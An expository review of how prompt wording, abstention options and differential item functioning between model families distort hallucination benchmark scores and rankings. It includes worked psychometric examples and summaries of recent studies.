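Some changes to a prompt also change the task. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats prompts as interchangeable only if they keep the task, answer format, reasoning level and scoring the same. Testers can average results over interchangeable prompts, but they should report the effects of other changes separately. For example, a model that guesses less after the tester adds "a wrong answer is worse than none" is following a new instruction, not reacting to a synonym.

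### The same score from different answers

In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) examined how a model's answers to individual questions vary across equivalent prompts. They say a benchmark shows prompt multiplicity for a model if the model answers at least one question differently under two of the prompts. Their main measure, ambiguity, is the share of questions whose answers differ in this way. They tested 16 models from six families, all from 2024 or earlier, on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. Depending on the benchmark, they varied the prompts by shuffling the answer options, shuffling the worked examples or paraphrasing the text with software.

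On the medical benchmark Med-HALT, Llama 2 13B Chat answered about 35% of the questions correctly, with a standard deviation across prompts of less than half a percentage point. Yet the model's answer changed with the prompt on about 60% of the questions. When the prompt changed, the model got some new questions right and about as many others wrong, so its score barely moved. In the same way, a student could score 35 out of 100 by getting questions 1 to 35 right or by getting 1 to 20 and 36 to 50 right.

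Llama 3 8B Instruct was equally accurate on Med-HALT, but its ambiguity was only 31%. On a question about a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease, it chose tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy, whatever the order of the options. The version without instruction tuning chose different drugs for different orders. A benchmark with one prompt records the same error for both models, but a doctor who asked twice would have a chance of catching it only in the version without instruction tuning, because that model's answer might change.

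Ambiguity rises with the number of prompts tested. If a model gives its usual answer 95% of the time, two prompts will disagree on roughly 10% of questions, but ten prompts will produce at least one disagreement on about 40%. Ganesh and colleagues therefore also calculate self-consistency, the chance that two randomly chosen prompts lead to the same answer, and call a question prompt-sensitive if this is below 80%. By that standard, most errors on TruthfulQA persisted across prompts, as we might expect of popular misconceptions, while many more of the errors on Med-HALT looked like guesses. Looking up documents reduced errors overall but added a new source of inconsistency, because rewording a question could change which documents were retrieved.

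All of this is consistent with a stable trait. Item response theory gives each answer a probability, so a model should sometimes pass and sometimes fail a question near its own level. The study does not compare rankings across prompts, but its TruthfulQA figures suggest that the top two models would rarely swap places. Llama 3 8B Instruct averaged 39% and Llama 2 13B Chat 33%, with standard deviations of about one point across prompts. The other four models in the main comparison averaged between 20% and 23%, so their order would probably change from prompt to prompt.

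### Errors that another wording corrects

Researchers can also sort errors by whether they persist. Kim and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B factual questions to answer from memory, then asked each question again in 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and five settings for how randomly the model chooses its words. If the model answered correctly in any of these attempts, they called the original error a semantic illusion. If it never answered correctly and never expressed uncertainty, they called the error a confabulation. With instructions that asked only for an answer, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions and 36% were confabulations.

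Labels based on about ten paraphrases mostly matched those based on all 30, with a κ of about 0.8, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The labels also changed less than the wording of the answers. Under different random settings, Llama gave an identical response only 34% of the time, but the label was the same 85% of the time.

Kim and colleagues interpret a semantic illusion as a sign that the model has the knowledge but applies it inconsistently, though the model may also have guessed correctly by luck. A question gets this label if the model answers just one paraphrase correctly, and for the typical question, Gemma succeeded on only 17% of paraphrases and Llama on 13%. A model with a 5% chance of guessing the answer each time would have a 79% chance of getting it right at least once in 30 independent attempts. Testing more paraphrases can turn a confabulation into a semantic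 illusion but never the reverse, so Kim and colleagues treat the share of confabulations as an upper bound on inaccessible knowledge. They call the labels "diagnostics, not intrinsic model properties".

Adding one instruction changed the results more than paraphrasing did. When one of the instructions included "If uncertain, say: I don't know", the share of confabulations fell from 36% to 4%, expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%, and semantic illusions hardly changed, at 64%. One expression of uncertainty under any condition was enough to change the label, so the models may still have given wrong answers to those questions without expressing uncertainty under other conditions. But when the prompt told them to say they didn't know, the models at least sometimes withheld most of the errors that no rewording could correct.

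### An option to say "unknown"

Allowing a model to abstain can also make it give fewer right answers. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three models logic problems in which a conclusion was either true or false, then repeated them with "Unknown" as a third option. The table shows the results for FLD, the harder of the two problem sets. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published figures.

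| Model | Right, two options | Wrong, two options | Right, with "Unknown" | Wrong, with "Unknown" | Chose "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.4% | 21.6% | 53.0% | 4.6% | 42.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 76.5% | 23.5% | 54.1% | 7.3% | 38.6% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 61.9% | 38.1% | 23.2% | 7.4% | 69.4% |

Ling and colleagues removed the "Unknown" option and reran the problems on which the models had abstained. The models got about 66% right, averaged over both sets, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The team concludes that the abstentions came from a bias rather than inability. When they replaced "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Cerulean", the models chose it almost as often. In one response, a model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

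However, a model could reach 66% by knowing only about a third of the answers and guessing the rest, which leaves room for a good deal of real doubt. Declining to answer at those odds makes sense if the penalty for a wrong answer is at least twice the reward for a right one. Abstaining also removed a larger share of the errors than of the right answers. GPT-5.4-nano got 76% right on the FLD problems it still answered, compared with 62% when it had to answer all of them.

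These results concern reasoning from supplied premises, where "unknown" can mean that the premises don't determine the answer, so they may not apply to recalling facts. The question format also made a large difference. On four-option questions about science, medicine, general knowledge and logic, the same models chose an added "Unknown" option only 0.2% to 7.4% of the time.

The experiment also shows that a comparison between models can change when they react differently to a new option. With two options, GPT-5.4-nano's rate of wrong answers was about 15 percentage points higher than Gemini's. Adding a third option, to abstain, closed this gap because GPT-5.4-nano used it far more. Yet the abstentions were highly repeatable. In three reruns, the models abstained all three times on 66% of the problems concerned, compared with the 8% expected if abstentions were independent. A tester who used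 only one format would have found a precise result, whichever format it was.

A stronger instruction can reduce hallucination so much that it hardly distinguishes one model from another. In a 50-item test in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), an instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient was alone enough to reduce hallucination to 0% for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini and to 6% (three items) for GPT-3.5 Turbo. But GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini also declined 10% of the items they should have answered.

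A prompt can change how confident a model must be to answer. In experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B tended to abstain when its confidence fell below about 39%, without being given a threshold. When the researchers stated a threshold, the model abstained more often as they raised it. The 39% is therefore better understood as a default than as a limit, and it was measured under a prompt that offered abstention as an option.

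### How far prompts move the criterion

Signal detection theory can show which part of a model's behaviour a prompt affects. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six open models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, testing each model before and after the training that makes it an assistant. Some prompts gave the share of AI texts as 20%, and others as 80%. The higher figure moved the criterion towards answering "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer whichever figure the prompt contained. Across all 72, the criterion moved by an average of 1.19, while sensitivity changed by only 0.14, in no consistent direction. Reversing the order of the two answers in the prompt moved the criterion by 0.78. Laubrock concludes that the criterion is "a property of the model together with the prompt".

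The models reacted differently. An ideal judge told that 80% of the texts were AI-written, rather than 20%, would raise the odds of answering "AI" sixteenfold. After training as an assistant, OLMo 3 Think raised them a little more than threefold and Gemma 3 4B about 40,000-fold. Part of this gap arises because some models give more extreme probabilities in general, but a ranking of models by how readily they answer "AI" would clearly depend on which percentage the prompt stated.

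In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) found much steadier differences between models, but they studied refusals, not hallucination. They gave 13 models safe and unsafe requests under 24 system prompts, which are instructions given before a conversation. The prompts covered eight priorities, such as answering directly or refusing harmful requests, each written at three levels of explicitness. All 13 models were more inclined to refuse under the "refuse" prompts than under the "answer" prompts, with an average criterion of 0.30 compared with 0.55. The effects on sensitivity were smaller and less consistent.

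Differences between models account for about 91% of the variation in the criterion, as calculated from the published test statistics. Prompt families account for 2% and degrees of explicitness for 1%. The remaining 6% includes any differences in how individual models reacted to the prompts. With a remainder that small, the models' criteria under one kind of prompt should correlate at about 0.94 with their criteria under another, so their order would hardly change. The true correlation may be lower, because the three commercial models answered 30 requests or fewer while the other ten answered 850, and some of the apparent difference between models could come from the different requests.

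This is compatible with the finding by Dong and colleagues that a model's readiness to act on one test did not predict its readiness on others. Gupta and Tanwisuth changed the instructions but kept the task, whereas Dong and colleagues changed the task. A model's rank among other models may stay the same when the instructions change but not when the task does.

The contrast with Laubrock's results is harder to explain. One plausible reason is that the models in the refusal study could usually tell safe requests from unsafe ones, with an average sensitivity of about 2.4, while sensitivity in the authorship study was often close to zero. Wording may affect a model more when it has little evidence to go on. If so, prompts should matter most on very obscure factual questions, which are common in hallucination tests.

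### Studies that compare rankings

Most experiments on hallucination report how often models hallucinate, but that rate can change while the ranking of models stays the same, or stay the same while the ranking changes. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) tested three wordings of a request to name who wrote academic papers, and the average hallucination rate barely changed. That test included only DeepSeek-R1, so it can't show whether wording changes the ranking. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) found that how often 17 models fabricated code depended heavily on whether a request sounded already approved or like an open question. The ranking would still stay the same if this framing affected all 17 equally.

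Other studies show that models do not always share such effects. *Phare* (2025) tested how well 17 models rejected false or controversial claims. When the user sounded more confident, 10 models performed significantly worse, by up to 15%. When told to be concise, 11 performed significantly worse, by up to 20%. These counts somewhat exaggerate the differences between models, since a model whose drop just missed statistical significance may have reacted almost as much as one whose drop just reached it. Still, if one model's performance fell by 20% and another's did not change, their ranking would reverse in many close comparisons.

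Very large differences between models should persist when the wording of the prompt changes. In *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), more forceful prompts generally made models invent more about images, though by different amounts and not with every increase in forcefulness. Averaged over the levels of tone, InternVL2.5-8B hallucinated in 3% of cases and DeepSeek-VL-7B in 62%.

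For a direct comparison of rankings, we have to turn to tests of other abilities. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, ranked 15 models under three prompts ranging from generic to specific. Changing the prompt typically shifted a model's overall score by only 14% of the gap between the best and worst models. But Kendall's τ between the rankings was only 0.683, which means that about 17 of the 105 pairs of models changed places, and some models moved by as many as seven positions. Most of the movement was in the middle of the table, where scores were close, while the top and bottom groups stayed apart.

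Rewording the grader's instructions has a similar effect. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested 12 versions of a grader's prompt on the same responses from six models. The resulting model rankings correlated with an average τ of 0.89. The safest and least safe models kept their ranks, and only models with similar scores switched places.

A model can also look unstable because of how its answers are graded. According to *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), much of the sensitivity to prompts in earlier studies arose because rigid scoring rules marked correct answers as wrong when a new prompt changed their form. When a language model graded the answers instead, scores and rankings varied much less across prompts. AA-Omniscience already uses a language model as its grader, so this problem should affect it less than it affects benchmarks that require an exact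 match.

To find out whether a lead depends on the prompt, *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) calculates the difference between two models separately for each of 100 prompts and then tests whether the average difference could be due to chance. Suppose one model's hallucination rate is 5 points lower on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of 10 points across prompts. With 100 prompts, the margin of error on the average is about 2 points, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. But if the differences follow a bell curve, the other model would hallucinate less on about 31% of prompts. A user who always works with one prompt needs to know that percentage as well as the average lead.

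### Reasoning effort and new versions

Reasoning effort can also change how often a model hallucinates, but the size of the effect differs between models. On HalluHard's legal questions, more effort lowered GPT-5.2's hallucination rate substantially but left Claude Opus 4.5's almost unchanged. In the launch results for AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues placed GPT-5 at minimal effort among the models with high knowledge and low reliability, and GPT-5.1 among those high on both. The two differ in version and possibly in effort, so the comparison can't show which made the difference.

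Unlike a new prompt, training can change the trait itself. Ling and colleagues compared four sizes of Gemma 4 before and after instruction tuning and found that the effect on readiness to abstain depended on model size. The tuned versions of the smaller models chose "Unknown" much more often than the untuned ones, but this gap mostly disappeared in the larger models.

Whether a new version looks better or worse can depend on the prompt. Laubrock compared each model before and after its training as an assistant, on three kinds of text and with three prompts. Sensitivity fell by 0.29 on average after training, but it fell under all three prompts in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and text. Moving the question from after the text to before it changed the estimated effect of training by 0.30 on average, about as much as the average effect.

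## Do the items work the same way for every model family?

Testers can reword a prompt and check whether the ranking of models holds. Comparing models from different developers also requires assuming that each question is equally hard for models with the same traits, whoever built them. If some questions are harder for Llama models than for Qwen models that know just as much and answer just as readily, the Llama models will have a higher hallucination rate without a greater tendency to hallucinate.

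### What it takes to compare two groups

Psychometricians call this assumption measurement invariance. William Meredith defined it in 1993, and Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, apply the definition to language models. Let X be the answers to a test, θ the trait, and g the group that a respondent belongs to, such as a model family. The test is invariant if

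F(X | θ, g) = F(X | θ)

for every pattern of answers, every trait level and every group. F stands for the distribution of answers, so the equation means that once we know a model's trait level, knowing its family does not help us predict its answers. Families can still differ in the trait. Even if every Claude model were more cautious than every Llama model, the test could be perfectly invariant.

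Researchers usually check invariance in stages. They write the answer to item i as a straight line plus noise,

X_i = α_i + λ_i θ + ε_i,

where the loading λ (lambda) is how strongly the answer depends on the trait, the intercept α (alpha) is the expected answer when the trait is zero, and ε (epsilon) is the noise. Each level in the table adds a condition to the one above it.

| Level | What must be the same in every group | What researchers may then compare |
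|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items depend on which trait | Whether the groups have the same traits at all |
| Metric | The loadings | How strongly the trait is related to other things, such as model size |
| Scalar | The intercepts | Average levels of the trait |

In the two-parameter model for right-or-wrong items, a(θ − b) equals aθ − ab, so the discrimination a acts as the loading and −ab acts as the intercept. A leaderboard that ranks Claude, GPT and Qwen models together needs scalar invariance, because a difference in intercepts would change the scores without any difference in the trait. With metric invariance alone, a researcher could still compare how steeply hallucination falls with model size in each family.

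Personality tests written for people fail at the lower levels when models take them. Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 a 60-item personality inventory 100 times. Among people, an item about being inventive has a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so the trait explains about 36% of the variance in the answers. For GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, or about 6% of the variance, and the item did not load above 0.30 on any of the five traits. All 100 sets of answers came from one model, and the team calls treating them as a population disputable. But *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a similar failure in an earlier study of three models, whose answers did not group into five traits.

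In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) gave models information about a particular person, including earlier survey answers, and had them answer a personality test as that person would. The models' answers mostly grouped into the five traits at least partly as expected, but no comparison with the human answers reached metric invariance. More than half of the items had loadings that differed significantly between models and humans.

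These studies compare models with people, so they do not show that a test works differently for Claude and Qwen. Sühr and colleagues argue that we cannot assume invariance between models either, because developers train them on different data. The general knowledge test MMLU has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions, so training a model on legal questions could raise its average score considerably, but few people would say the model had become more intelligent.

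Full invariance may be too strict a requirement. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, notes that researchers who compare countries dispute it. One critic is Christian Welzel, whose own index of emancipative values does not reach invariance across countries. If widely used surveys of people fail the strict standard, a hallucination benchmark probably will too. It is more useful for a buyer to know how many items work differently, by how much, and whether the differences are large enough to change a ranking.

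### Testing a single item

An item that breaks invariance shows differential item functioning (DIF). The DIF is uniform if the item is harder for one group by the same amount at every trait level, and non-uniform if the amount depends on the trait level. For example, DIF is non-uniform if a knowledge question has the same difficulty for two model families but a discrimination of 2 in one and 0.5 in the other. Among models with a trait level one unit above the question's difficulty, 88% of the first family and 62% of the second answer correctly. One unit below it, the first family does worse, with 12% correct against 38%.

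Logistic regression can detect both forms. For each item, the tester fits

log-odds of hallucinating = β₀ + β₁T + β₂G + β₃(T × G),

where T is the model's trait level, and G is 1 for one family and 0 for the other. If β₂ and β₃ are both zero, family makes no difference once we know the trait level. If only β₂ differs from zero, the DIF is uniform. If β₃ differs from zero, it is non-uniform.

The Mantel-Haenszel test uses only counts, so it is easier to follow by hand. Suppose a tester wants to check one question using 20 models from family X and 20 from family Y. The tester sorts the models into bands by their hallucination rate on the rest of the test, then counts how many in each band hallucinated on this question.

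| Band | Family X | Family Y |
|---|---|---|
| Low rate on the rest of the test | 6 of 15 (40%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| High rate on the rest of the test | 4 of 5 (80%) | 9 of 15 (60%) |
| All models | 10 of 20 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |

Within each band, X models hallucinated more often than Y models with similar rates elsewhere. The two families did equally well overall because most X models are in the low band.

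To combine the bands, the tester multiplies the number of X models that hallucinated by the number of Y models that did not, and divides by the number of models in the band. This gives 6 × 4 / 20 = 1.2 in the low band and 4 × 6 / 20 = 1.2 in the high band. The opposite products, X models that did not hallucinate times Y models that did, give 9 × 1 / 20 = 0.45 and 1 × 9 / 20 = 0.45. Dividing the first sum by the second gives

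2.4 / 0.9 = 2.67.

At the same general level, the odds of hallucinating on this question are 2.67 times as high for an X model. The natural logarithm of 2.67 is 0.98, so the question is shifted against family X by about one logit, the unit of θ and b.

Even a shift this large could be due to chance here. With only 40 models, a difference at least this big would appear almost half the time if the question were fair. If the proportions stayed the same, the tester would need about 75 unrelated models in each family to rule out chance for this one question, and more to check a hundred questions at once. Few developers have released 75 models, and models from the same developer are not independent.

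### How a few items can change a total

Suppose now that families X and Y have exactly the same traits, and that both hallucinate on half the items of a fair 100-item test. On 20 of the items, something shifts family X by one logit, which raises its rate on them from 50% to 73.1%. Its total becomes

(80 × 50% + 20 × 73.1%) / 100 = 54.6%.

Family X now appears to hallucinate 4.6 percentage points more often than family Y, even though the two families do not differ in the trait. A tester who compared one model from each family might not notice the gap, because chance moves a rate based on 100 items by about 5 points. If the tester wrote 10,000 items with the same proportion of shifted items, chance would move the rate by only half a point, so the gap would remain and would look firmly established.

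DIF can also cancel out. If ten items had a shift against X and ten had an equal shift against Y, the totals would match. So many items can show DIF without affecting a ranking, but a few items that all shift in the same direction can make it wrong.

In this example we know which 80 items are fair, but a real tester could not work that out from the answers alone. We could instead assume that the 20 shifted items are fair. Family X would then have a trait level one logit higher than family Y, and the other 80 items would be unusually easy for X. Both descriptions give exactly the same probability for every answer, so a tester can detect DIF only relative to anchor items, which the tester assumes are fair.

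Testers often choose anchors by purification. They start with all the items, set aside those with the most DIF, re-estimate the trait from the rest and repeat. In the example, the average shift against X is 0.2 logits. Measured from that average, the 20 shifted items appear 0.8 logits too hard for X and the 80 fair ones 0.2 logits too easy, so purification would remove the right items. If 60 items had the shift, they would appear 0.4 logits too hard and the 40 fair items 0.6 logits too easy, so purification would remove the fair ones. If all 100 had the shift, no item would show any DIF, and the whole effect would look like a difference in the trait.

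### Near ties between families

The most thorough study of DIF between model families concerns ability tests. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) used right-or-wrong scores from five benchmarks: MMLU, its harder successor MMLU-Pro, the reasoning test BIG-Bench Hard, and the common-sense tests HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Each data set covered between 1,823 and 5,000 models. The researchers used the models' names to assign them to the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral or Phi family.

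They first had to separate differential item functioning (DIF) from ordinary differences in ability. Without using the family labels, they predicted how well each model would do on each item from its pattern of strengths and weaknesses, which they represented with between 8 and 128 dimensions. They then calculated how much better or worse each family did on an item than predicted. An item's DIF score was the gap between the family that did best relative to prediction and the one that did worst.

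The researchers split the models' owners, such as companies and individual developers, into two halves, because choosing items and comparing models on the same answers could have produced differences that were only noise. They used the models of one half to find the 50% of items with the least DIF, scored the models of the other half on those items, and then swapped the halves. They chose items separately within each subject and difficulty level and weighted them so that the shorter test kept the original mix of subjects and difficulty.

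Shortening a test changes some rankings even when items are removed at random, so the researchers drew 1,000 random subsets for comparison, with the same number of items from each subject and level of easiness. The table covers pairs of models from different families whose full-benchmark scores were within one percentage point of each other.

| Benchmark | Agreement between full and low-DIF rankings (Kendall's τ) | Near-tied pairs that reversed, low-DIF items | Near-tied pairs that reversed, random items | Difference in points |
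|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.924 | 47.1% | 18.5% | 28.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.915 | 42.1% | 25.2% | 16.9 |
| MMLU | 0.930 | 40.7% | 16.3% | 24.4 |
| HellaSwag | 0.948 | 30.9% | 11.4% | 19.5 |
| WinoGrande | 0.900 | 33.8% | 34.7% | −0.9 |

The overall rankings held up well when models were scored on just the low-DIF items, with only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs from different families changing order. Near ties reversed much more often in four of the five benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, 47.1% of them reversed, so a slight lead on the full benchmark was almost no help in predicting which model would lead on the low-DIF items.

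Differences between families explain only part of this increase in reversals. Near-tied models from the same family but different owners also reversed more often with low-DIF items than with random items, by 10.2 to 10.5 points in those four benchmarks, so selecting low-DIF items evidently changes the test in other ways too. The increase was 6.7 to 18.0 points larger for pairs from different families, and this difference is the better estimate of the effect of family.

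The effect persisted in several checks. When Zheng and Yang matched the random subsets more closely on how well their items separate models, the excess was 14.2 to 24.0 points. A different method of adjusting for ability reduced it to between 7.5 and 23.1 points. The effect also extended beyond near ties. Among all pairs within five percentage points of each other, the share reversed was 5.2 to 19.1 points higher with low-DIF items than with random ones. The effect remained in all four benchmarks when any one family was left out.

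The DIF was also partly repeatable. Items among the 20% with the most DIF in one half of the owners were also in the top 20% in the other half 31.5% to 38.5% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. This was true of WinoGrande too, although its near ties reversed no more often than with random items. Real DIF does not have to change a ranking, as in the example where the shifts cancel.

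On the low-DIF items, each family did better on some benchmarks and worse on others, so these results give no reason to adjust every Qwen or Llama score in one direction. The cause of the DIF is unknown. Two language models compared 250 high-DIF items with similar low-DIF ones, without labels showing which was which, and found no type of content that reliably distinguished them.

On BIG-Bench Hard, models with nearly equal totals succeed on different items, partly according to which answer category is correct, which has little to do with the content of the question. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) found this pattern in a study of 1,348 models, including some whose totals differed by only seven correct answers out of 5,761. When the researchers removed the estimated contribution of the answer categories from the scores, the order of the models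 changed. A benchmark whose correct answers are mostly "no" would therefore favour some models over others that reason equally well. HALOGEN's yes-or-no questions have this weakness.

All of these are tests of ability, and most have fixed answer options. None includes a hallucination rate, and models could not gain points by abstaining. The results show that DIF between families is common enough to matter for close comparisons, but not how large it is on a hallucination test.

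### The same questions in other languages

DIF can also arise between languages rather than model families, when the same models take a test in translation. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave about 100 models translated versions of two benchmarks, with school mathematics problems in 11 languages and MMLU questions in 7. An item shows DIF if translation makes it harder or easier than expected from how hard the language is for models in general.

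The team used as anchors the quarter of items whose difficulty rank changed least between languages. Of the remaining items, 48.3% of the mathematics problems and 31.8% of the MMLU questions showed DIF relative to English. The proportion was highest for languages that are distant from English and less common in benchmarks. In Swahili, it was 63% for mathematics and 69% for MMLU. Across both benchmarks, the average item's shift changed the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points for a model that would otherwise have an even chance.

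Item difficulty carried over best between languages. Rankings of items by difficulty were moderately similar across languages, while rankings by discrimination were barely related. The most discriminating hallucination questions in English therefore cannot be expected to be the most discriminating in Swahili.

Model rankings were again more stable than the items. Dhar and colleagues used results in one language to choose the most informative half of the mathematics problems. That half ranked new models in another language almost as the full test did, with a typical correlation of about 0.95. For MMLU, the typical correlation was 0.88 with the simplest item response model and lower with more complex ones. All the language models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so the results may differ for leading models.

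A hallucination rate measured in English is therefore a poor guide to the rate in another language, even if the ranking is roughly right. This study did not address whether translation affects some families more than others. That seems likely, though it is conjecture, because developers differ in how much text they use from each language.

### Unfair items or a second ability

DIF may often reflect a real difference between models. If family X does worse on 20 medical questions than its general level predicts, the cause may be weaker medical knowledge. Removing those questions to make the test fairer would then hide a weakness that a hospital needs to know about.

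The objection is sound, and it can't be answered with statistics. Briggs's *Differential Item Functioning* describes DIF as necessary but not sufficient for bias. Whether a shift is a flaw depends on what the tester wants to measure. Medical knowledge belongs in a test of general factual reliability, but it is a distraction in a test of only how readily a model answers without knowing. Researchers sometimes look for DIF deliberately. Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, use it to find where the abilities of students and chatbots differ.

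A study of refusals shows how a second ability can produce DIF. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers of 81 models to 398 requests from HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse to help with harmful tasks. The researchers compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models, using the Mantel-Haenszel test with three bands. They simulated 5,000 sets of answers without any DIF to decide which differences were too large to be due to chance.

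When the researchers matched the models on their overall HarmBench score, 13 requests showed DIF. HarmBench mixes direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. When they matched models separately on each type, only one request still showed DIF. A statistical model with one trait for each type also predicted held-out answers better than any single-trait model. Scores on the copyright requests were the least related to the others, which makes sense because whether a model reproduces a song depends largely on whether it has memorised it.

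Matching on a narrower score can also hide a real difference between developers, so Stewart and colleagues are cautious about concluding that the 13 items were fair and the single score was at fault. If one developer had trained its models to be especially strict about song lyrics, the shift would affect most of the copyright requests. Matching on the copyright score would then hide it, just as a shift in all 100 items disappears in the earlier example.

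The objection applies to hallucination tests because the hallucination rate depends on at least two traits. For example, models A and B from the two-step tree have the same total if about 12% of the items are hard, although A knows more and answers more readily. A tester who matched them on that total would find the easy items about 0.8 logits harder for B and the hard items about 1.2 logits harder for A. Every item would seem to show DIF, although the example is set up so that none does.

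A sensible DIF test for hallucination would therefore match models on both traits and examine each step of the tree separately, because a single comparison of hallucination rates would mix differences at the two steps. The first check would be whether models from different families with the same answering tendency attempt a question equally often. The second would be whether, among the models that attempt it, those with the same knowledge are right equally often. A difference at the first step might come from a developer's rules about medical advice, and a difference at the second from a gap in the training data.

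### What could favour one family in a hallucination test

No published study appears to have tested hallucination benchmark items for differential item functioning (DIF) between model families. Several features of these benchmarks could produce DIF, but the evidence for each is indirect.

Testers often try out questions on existing models and keep the ones that are hard for those models. Jackson and colleagues did this for AA-Omniscience, using models from several laboratories. Such screening could penalise other models from the same families. Suppose three models each hallucinate on half of a large pool of questions, and the tester keeps only those on which the first model hallucinated. The second model is from the same family as the first and shares 80% of its errors, while the third is from another family and shares 60%. Their hallucination rates on the remaining questions will be 80%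 and 60%, even though they had equal rates on the full pool.

The arithmetic is certain, but the size of the effect on any actual leaderboard is conjecture. Screening against several developers' models should spread the penalty more evenly, though families left out of the screening would still have an advantage. A DIF test within the benchmark could easily miss the problem, because screening affects all the questions that remain. To detect it, a tester would need to compare results on screened and unscreened questions.

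Training cutoffs, the dates when developers stop collecting data, are another plausible cause. If one family has an earlier cutoff, questions about recent events, such as court rulings, will be harder for it than for an equally knowledgeable family with a later one. No one seems to have measured this on a hallucination test, but a tester could check it fairly easily by dating the fact behind each question and comparing families on the facts that predate every model's cutoff.

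Families may also differ in what they refuse to discuss. If a model declines a question about drug doses for safety reasons, and could not have answered it correctly, the refusal lowers its hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience without showing that it can detect gaps in its knowledge. The HarmBench study provides some support. When Stewart and colleagues matched models within each subject instead of each type of request, two requests about cybercrime still showed DIF between OpenAI and Anthropic models. Those requests were harmful, however, and it is conjecture that ordinary questions about health or law have the same effect.

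For graders, the evidence is somewhat stronger. *CrossCheckGPT* compares Vicuna and Mistral and shows that the checker's family can reverse a ranking, at least for one pair of models and one method. It is unknown whether a grader that is given a reference answer would also favour models from its own family. If it did so only on ambiguous answers, those items would show DIF, but if it did so equally on every item, the bias would look like a difference in the trait.

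### Data for a test that nobody has run

Some of the data needed to test this already exists. AIMS's *MedHELM MedHallu*, a page in a Stanford collection of benchmark results, gives scores for 13 models on each item. The models label medical answers as hallucinated or faithful, so the scores measure how well they detect hallucinations, which may have little to do with how often they produce them. Thirteen models are also far too few to compare families.

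The Whiteboard data are closer to the subject, and fixed rules produced the scores, so no grader could have favoured models from its own family. But Tang and colleagues tested an average of only four or five models per provider, so only very large shifts would be detectable. Comparing large groups, such as open and commercial models, would be more realistic with these data.

The largest suitable set is the TruthfulQA answers that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected from up to 192 models. A researcher could compare the 36 Qwen models with all the others. If about half the models pass a given question, a difference in its difficulty between the two groups would have to be roughly 0.7 logits to stand out from chance. Correcting for testing 817 questions raises that threshold to about 1.5 logits. Both figures assume that the models are independent, so the real thresholds are higher. The noisy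 marking of TruthfulQA would make differences even harder to find.

Such a study would cover only the repetition of popular errors, and *TruthfulQA* (2021) warns that a good result does not imply truthfulness in a specialised field. AA-Omniscience measures another kind of hallucination, and Artificial Analysis should already have answers from at least 86 models to each of its questions. The firm could use these answers to check whether the questions work the same way for the largest model families, though it would probably detect only large differences.
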